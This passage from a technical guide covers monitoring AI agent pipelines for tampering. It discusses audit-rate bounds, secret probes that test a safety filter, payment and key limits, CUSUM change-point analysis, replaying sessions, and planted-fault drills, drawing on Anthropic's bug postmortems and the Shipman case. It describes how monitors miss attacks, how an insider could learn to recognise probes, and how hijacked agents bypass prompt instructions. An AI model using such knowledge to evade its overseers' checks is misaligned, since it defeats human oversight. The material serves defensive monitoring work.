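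Anand and Pappas prove a similar bound for their robot team, which surveys an area and pools its measurements in a shared map. One robot is compromised and may report false values. The others can measure the same spot again, but each check costs time they could have spent surveying. When checks are not nearly certain, the main term of the bound on undetected error is roughly

$$\epsilon V\,\frac{1-q}{(1-\beta)\,q}.$$

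Here $V$ is the largest error possible in one report, $q$ is the lowest chance that another robot checks a report, $\beta$ is the check's false-alarm rate, and $\epsilon$ is the number of extra alarms the attacker is prepared to cause. With one extra alarm and very few false ones, the bound is the largest single harm multiplied by $(1-q)/q$, as it was for the audits. In the experiments, the measured error stayed below the bound or within its margin of error when the researchers set $\epsilon$ to the number of alarms the attacker actually caused.

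The bound becomes useless if some reports have no chance of being checked. This can happen when the other robots use their whole budget early, so the paper proposes reserving some checks until no more reports can arrive. If the robots reserve $R$ random checks in total and each chooses from at most $E$ unchecked reports, every report has at least a $1 - e^{-R/E}$ chance of being checked. An operator can get the same protection by drawing each day's audit sample after the day has ended.

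The operator should also set the audit rate by a fixed rule. When language models controlled the honest robots, the number of checks per robot ranged from 1 to 13 per episode under the same instructions. The models also didn't clearly check extreme values more often. They checked 68% of the compromised robot's extreme false reports and 62% of its honest ones, a difference that could be due to chance. An operator who asks a model to "audit suspicious sessions" therefore has no guarantee about how many it will check or which ones.

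### Secret probes

Operators can also test the filter by sending it requests that it should block. These probes don't depend on what users send, so they can reveal very small changes. Suppose the invented pipeline's filter normally blocks every probe, and the operator sends 20 a day. If someone weakens the filter so that it misses 10% of forbidden requests, there is an 88% chance that at least one probe gets through on the first day, whereas the CUSUM chart took six days on average to raise an alarm.

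Probes have a much greater advantage over the chart when blocks fall from 200 to 198.6. The filter then misses 0.7% of the requests it used to block, and 20 probes a day would reveal this in about eight days on average, compared with 350 days for the chart. This assumes that the filter misses probes as often as it misses real attacks. The filter might block every obvious attack but miss subtler ones, so the probes need to include difficult cases from every important category.

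Like the probes that test for a swapped model, these must be hard for an attacker to recognise. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) gives a useful model of what to keep secret. It assumes that the attacker knows the monitoring method, since companies often publish theirs, and can query the model without limit. The attacker does not know the detector's secret key and never sees whether the detector has flagged an answer. Without that feedback, repeated attempts do not make the next one more likely to avoid detection.

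An operator could apply the same principle by using a secret key to choose probes from a large private collection and to decide when to send them. The results should go to a system that the pipeline's administrators cannot read, because an insider who sees which requests triggered an investigation could learn to recognise the probes. Replacing used probes regularly would limit the damage from a leak.

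### Limits on what a session can do

Audits and probes limit how many harmful sessions occur before discovery, and the operator can limit the harm in each one. Suppose the invented pipeline's agent can pay a new recipient at most \$500 per session, and reviewers audit 20% of such sessions. On average, four harmful sessions escape before one is caught, and together they cost at most \$2,000. If the limit were \$50,000, those four could cost \$200,000.

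An attacker who can hijack many sessions at once can get around a per-session limit. Forty payments of \$500 would cost \$20,000 in a day, so the operator also needs a daily limit on all payments to new recipients. The operator can set similar limits on how many customer records the agent reads or how many outside addresses it emails, and may require a person's approval for deleting data or paying a large sum. A separate program has to enforce these rules, since a hijacked agent could ignore instructions in its prompt.

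Leaked keys need another kind of limit, because they keep working after the session ends. A key that expires after ten minutes and opens only one customer's records limits the loss even if nobody notices the leak. In a safer design, the agent never receives the key, and a separate service adds it to each approved request.

The pipeline can also undo some changes automatically. In power-grid simulations, Urbina and colleagues compared a basic controller with one that adds up past errors and keeps correcting until they disappear. With the basic controller, an attacker who had taken over the equipment could hold the grid away from its normal frequency without being detected, but the other controller brought it back. The attacker could still cause a large, brief deviation, and a sudden deviation can permanently damage generators.

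For an agent, the equivalent would be a nightly job that restores the filter's settings and the system prompt from an approved copy. An attacker who weakened the filter so that it blocked 20 fewer sessions a day would then get at most about 20 extra sessions through before having to weaken it again, even if no chart raised an alarm. The job would not recover a leaked key or reverse a completed payment, so the agent would still need strict limits on its access to keys and on its payments.

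## Telling ordinary change from compromise after an alarm

A CUSUM alarm is evidence that a distribution has changed, but it doesn't identify the cause. When daily blocks in the invented pipeline fall from 200 to 180, users may be making fewer forbidden requests, a provider may have updated part of the filter, or someone may have tampered with it. To tell these apart, the operator estimates when the change began, looks for events near that date and then tests the pipeline one component at a time.

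### Estimating the change point

In the ten-day example that introduced CUSUM, the alarm came on day 10, and the estimated start of the shift was day 5, just after the sum was last at zero. Day 5 is the start date that best fits the counts, assuming a shift of the size the chart is tuned to detect.

The CUSUM statistic is the largest of several running totals, one for each date the change could have started. Comparing the totals shows how uncertain the estimated start date is. With $k = 0.5$, the difference between two totals is the log-likelihood ratio of their start dates.

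| Assumed first day of the change | Total by day 10 | Day 5 fits better by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.14 | 16 |
| 2 | 4.14 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.64 | 10 |
| 4 | 4.43 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5.93 | – |
| 6 | 4.93 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 4.71 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 2.71 | 25 |

The operator should therefore look at everything that changed between day 2 and day 7. Hourly counts would not narrow this window much unless the filter had stopped blocking altogether. If the change was gradual, the search should start before day 2, because a gradual change has no single start date and the sum may still have been returning to zero after it began.

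### Matching the date against known changes

The operator compares this window with the release log, traffic records and any notices from providers. Zhang and colleagues list changed settings and refreshed search indexes among the causes of drift, so the log should include those as well as new software versions.

A release close in time to an alarm is weak evidence that the release caused it. If a team releases something every week, a six-day window will contain a release about six times out of seven, whatever caused the alarm. An attacker may also have timed the compromise to coincide with a release.

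The lack of a match is weak evidence too, because providers can take weeks to publish what happened. On 9 September 2025, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on the company's status page, gave dates for two bugs that had made some Claude answers worse. The first had begun 35 days earlier. A third bug, which affected Opus 4.1 from 25 August, appeared only in the company's full account on 17 September, so an operator whose Opus 4.1 pipeline changed when the bug began would have waited more than three weeks for an explanation.

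### Rerunning stored sessions one component at a time

The operator next reruns stored sessions on *pinned* versions (exact saved copies) of the model, filter, tools and system prompt. The operator starts with the versions from before the change, replaces one with today's and compares the results. Because the sessions are the same each time, differences in traffic cannot affect the comparison.

Replaying a session requires complete records. Zhang and colleagues recommend logging the identifier and hash of every retrieved text, which lets the operator check whether a document has changed since the session. During the replay, the agent should receive the recorded tool results so that it doesn't resend emails or repeat payments. If it makes a call with no recorded result, the operator needs an isolated copy of the tool. Comparing two versions of a tool in isolation can also expose a malicious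 one. With postmark-mcp, emails sent through version 1.0.16 would have reached a test mail server with one more recipient than those sent through the previous version.

It helps to test components in both directions, adding each new one to the old pipeline and then restoring each old one in the new pipeline. In April 2026, Anthropic found a harmful instruction in Claude Code's system prompt by removing lines and running a broader set of evaluations. The instruction had caused the problem in combination with other prompt changes, so adding it to an older prompt might have had a much smaller effect.

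If a filter's decisions are partly random, rerunning only the sessions it blocked will be misleading. Some of those sessions scored just above the threshold by chance and will pass the second time, even if the filter hasn't changed. The operator can avoid this by rerunning all the sessions from a period, or by running the blocked ones through the old filter again for comparison.

A component may still be faulty even if a rerun finds no fault. In the spring of 2026, two unrelated experiments at Anthropic made the idle-session bug hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. According to InfoQ (2026), the company's staff were also using different builds from the public. Reruns should therefore use the exact production build and settings, and recreate conditions such as an hour's idle time. Rare faults also require many reruns. If a fault affects one session in 100,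 it takes about 300 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Suppose the weakened filter consists of a classifier rented from a provider and a blocking threshold that the operator sets. The operator takes 20,000 sessions from before the window, 200 of which the filter blocked at the time.

| Check | New traffic | Provider update | Tampering with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks when today's filter screens the old sessions | 200 | About 180 | About 180 |
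| Today's scores compared with the logged ones | Same | Different | Same |
| Threshold compared with the approved copy | Same | Same | Higher, with no approved change |
| Outside evidence | A customer left, or the mix of tasks changed | The provider confirms an update | Access records show an edit nobody can explain |

The first two rows show which part changed, but not whether anyone had permission to change it. A colleague who raised the threshold and forgot to record it would produce nearly the same results as an intruder. An intruder at the provider could also produce the results in the middle column, except that the provider would have no update to confirm. To find out whether the change was authorized, the operator has to check access records and signed hashes and question the people responsible.

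### Reading the sessions behind the alarm

When the number of blocked sessions falls, the operator needs to find the sessions the filter should have blocked. From day 5 through day 10, the invented pipeline allowed about 118,900 sessions, of which the old filter would have blocked about 120. A reviewer reading sessions at random would find one in every 990. If only the threshold has changed, the operator can apply the old one to the logged scores and list all 120. If the provider has replaced the classifier, the old scores are no longer available for new sessions, but a second filter can produce a rough list.

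A reviewer then checks what the sessions have in common. If they come from many users and every category, someone may simply have chosen a poor setting. If half of them come from one account that first appeared on day 5, its owner may have known about the weakness in advance.

If the reruns point to new traffic as the cause, the reviewer should also read a sample of the allowed sessions from that traffic before accepting it as harmless. Blocks could have fallen because attackers learned to reword their requests to get past an unchanged filter.

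Stored traces can also turn a vague complaint into a specific behaviour that engineers can try to reproduce. InfoQ reports that, during the Claude Code episode, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had moved from researching first towards editing first. Anthropic's account did not confirm every claim in her analysis.

### A harmless cause: Anthropic's three bugs

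*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), the full account of the 2025 bugs, shows how misleading a match in time can be. On 5 August, Anthropic introduced a bug that sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests across servers sharply raised that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. Two other bugs had begun on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes discarded the most likely next token.

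Complaints jumped on 29 August, and a chart of complaints would probably have put the change point there. The routine change matched that date, but Anthropic did not at first connect it with the complaints. Even that connection would have explained only part of the problem, because reversing the change would have returned the misrouting to a low level and left the original bug in place.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to unreported conversations, which made the faults harder to reproduce. The token bug was especially difficult because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic has since begun running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

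Customers could have checked whether the fault was their own by rerunning stored sessions through both Anthropic and another company that sells access to Claude, such as Google. The misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two bugs affected neither service. If the answers were worse through Anthropic than through Google, the customer's prompt or tools were unlikely to be the cause. Each rerun would have needed a new conversation, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

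### A malicious insider: Harold Shipman

The best real-world evidence on using charts to detect a hidden attacker comes from medicine. Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered patients for more than two decades. A public inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims. Aylin, Best and colleagues (*Following Shipman*, 2003) applied CUSUM charts to deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors between 1993 and 1999 to find out whether routine monitoring could have exposed him.

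| Increase in deaths the chart was tuned to detect | Doctors flagged | Shipman among them | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 33 | Yes | 32 |
| 4 standard deviations | 12 | Yes | 11 |

If all the others flagged were innocent, precision was 3% for the first chart and 8% for the second. The stricter chart was also likely to be slow. Thomas's *Could maths have caught Shipman?* puts Shipman's excess in the early 1990s at about ten deaths a year, or 1.7 standard deviations. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of four standard deviations subtracts an allowance of two each year, so an excess of 1.7 would not usually have accumulated. By 1998 the excess had reached 6.6 standard deviations.

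Estimates of how much earlier the charts could have raised an alarm differ widely. In *Shipman's statistical legacy*, Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) cite a 2003 analysis by Spiegelhalter and others in which a related method could have detected Shipman at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest and after about 64 of the killings. They stress that this was possible only in theory, because nobody had the necessary data. According to evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later investigation into deaths at an English hospital, the 1993–99 charts could have given a warning about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. According to the same evidence, the alarm would have shown that Shipman was an outlier, but not that he was a murderer.

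Health authorities then had to investigate the other 11 doctors. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) describes how this was done for five in West Sussex. The investigators first adjusted the death rates more carefully for age and sex, but the rates were still 45% to 139% above the local average. They then found that more than a third of the deaths were in nursing homes, compared with about a tenth nationally, and that the doctors with the largest share of such deaths had the highest death rates. Finally, two experienced doctors read the records of 153 patients who had died and found no evidence of poor care.

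In 39 cases, neither reader would have been willing to certify the death, and the stated cause often did not seem to fit the patient's history. These cases nearly produced a false lead, but the explanation turned out to be sparse records. Agent logs with missing steps could look suspicious for the same reason. The readers also knew which doctors were under investigation and saw no records from other doctors. An operator can improve on this by mixing suspect sessions with ordinary ones and not telling reviewers which are which.

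Without that comparison, reviewers may find real problems that did not cause the alarm. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined 154 investigated alerts from CUSUM-type charts of deaths in English hospitals. The hospitals found care they could improve in 69% of cases, but thought failings might have affected patients' outcomes in only 25%. They reviewed a median of 24 patients' records per alert, and investigations that included such reviews took a median of one year.

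Better adjustment would have prevented some of the Shipman false alarms. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, gives a CUSUM score that depends on each patient's expected chance of death, $p$. To detect a rise in the odds of death by a factor of $R$, the chart adds

$$\log\frac{R}{1-p+Rp}\ \text{ for a death}, \qquad \log\frac{1}{1-p+Rp}\ \text{ for a survival}.$$

With $R = 2$, the death of a patient with a 1% risk adds 0.68, while that of a patient with a 30% risk adds 0.43. Survival subtracts 0.01 for the first patient and 0.26 for the second. An operator could adjust for risk in the same way, using each session's expected chance of a block given the type of task and customer. The data on family doctors did not include nursing-home residence, so the charts could not adjust for it.

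Finding an ordinary cause for an alarm does not rule out harm. Billett and colleagues point out that care in nursing homes may be poor, so a high death rate there needs its own investigation. Similarly, if a new customer caused an alarm, that customer's sessions may still be unsafe.

### What to do before the cause is known

An investigation may take days, and a compromised agent can keep doing harm throughout. The operator can preserve the evidence first, then limit the damage with steps that are easy to reverse.

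1. **Preserve the evidence.** The operator copies the logs, the running filter, the prompt, the agent's memory and the installed tools to a system that the pipeline's administrators cannot change. Attackers may remove their own traces, as when the developer of postmark-mcp deleted the package from npm.

2. **Restrict what the agent can do.** The agent can continue to read and draft while a person approves payments, deletions and messages to new addresses. If the evidence suggests that someone has stolen credentials, the operator replaces them immediately.

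3. **Switch to a trusted version.** This should be one that the team has verified, from before the whole window of possible start dates. For the weakened filter, that means before day 2, because a version from day 4 may already include the change. Older versions may lack security fixes, so the operator has to check for those first.

Anthropic took the third step in September 2025. It could not reproduce the token bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

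Switching to the trusted filter also provides more evidence if the operator keeps the suspect one running on the same sessions without letting it block any. In the example, the trusted filter would block about 20 sessions a day that the suspect one would allow. One day of this comparison is more informative than waiting to see whether the total returns to 200.

The chart's sum is above the threshold and would keep raising alarms, so the usual practice is to reset it to zero, as in *Severe head injury in children*, which charts deaths in intensive care. The operator should reset only the sum and keep the baseline at 200 blocks with a standard deviation of 14. If the filter is still weak, the chart will then raise another alarm in about six days on average, or about four with a head start. A moving baseline should exclude all data from day 2 onwards until a review has explained the change.

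Repeated alarms deserve as much attention as the first. In the hospital system that Cecil and colleagues studied, the regulator pursued 79% of alerts when the hospital had no earlier alert for the same condition in the past year, but only 44% when it did. An attacker could exploit such a habit by causing a few harmless alarms first.

### Testing the monitor with planted faults

The team can test how well this process works by planting faults on randomly chosen dates. One person picks the dates and keeps them in a sealed record, so the people who respond to alarms don't know when a drill is under way. That person checks every alarm against the record so that nobody dismisses a real attack as a drill.

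A drill should not expose users to harm. The team can imitate a weakened filter by keeping the real one in place and sending the monitor the results from a weakened copy. They can imitate a stolen payment by using a test account and a recipient they control.

Some drills should contain no fault. The table shows how the CUSUM of total blocks, with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, should perform if the team counts any alarm within 60 days as a detection.

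| Planted change | Typical time to an alarm | Alarms within 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 465 days | 12% |
| Sudden fall from 200 to 198.6 blocks a day | 350 days | 16% |
| Fall that grows by one block every day | A little over two weeks | Nearly all |
| Sudden fall from 200 to 180 | 6 days | Nearly all |

Without the blank drills, the team might conclude that the chart detects one in six of the smallest faults, even though about three-quarters of those alarms would have happened without a fault.

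Rare faults need a different test, such as planting 20 single hijacked sessions over several months and counting how many the reviewers identify. The strict detector described earlier flags about 11 hijacks in 40, so it should flag five or six of these. If the reviewers report only two, they are probably overlooking real attacks among the false alerts.

For each drill, the team records when the fault began, when the alarm came and when someone acted on it. The delay between alarm and action can be the longest. In the English hospital system, a median of 15 weeks passed between an alarm and the letter informing the hospital. The team should also record whether the investigation identified the right component and how far the estimated change point was from the true one. The results must include missed faults, because averaging the delay over detected faults alone would make the monitor look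 better than it is.

Live drills are too slow to give precise figures. Even if the team detects all 20 planted faults, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. They can run many more trials on stored data, for example by removing a tenth of the blocks from one day onwards and repeating this for every start date. These trials share much of the same history, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 independent ones.

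Past incidents provide realistic faults for testing. After the idle-session bug, Anthropic gave its automated code reviewer the changes that had caused it. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 with all the relevant code, but not on Opus 4.6. One bug is little evidence of how well the reviewer works in general, but a team that saves each incident will gradually build a useful set of test cases.

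The collection should include a fault that the current charts cannot detect. For example, the team could install a test email tool that copies every message to an address they own. The agent's traces would look normal, so the drill would test whether anyone compares the mail log with the recipients the agent requested.
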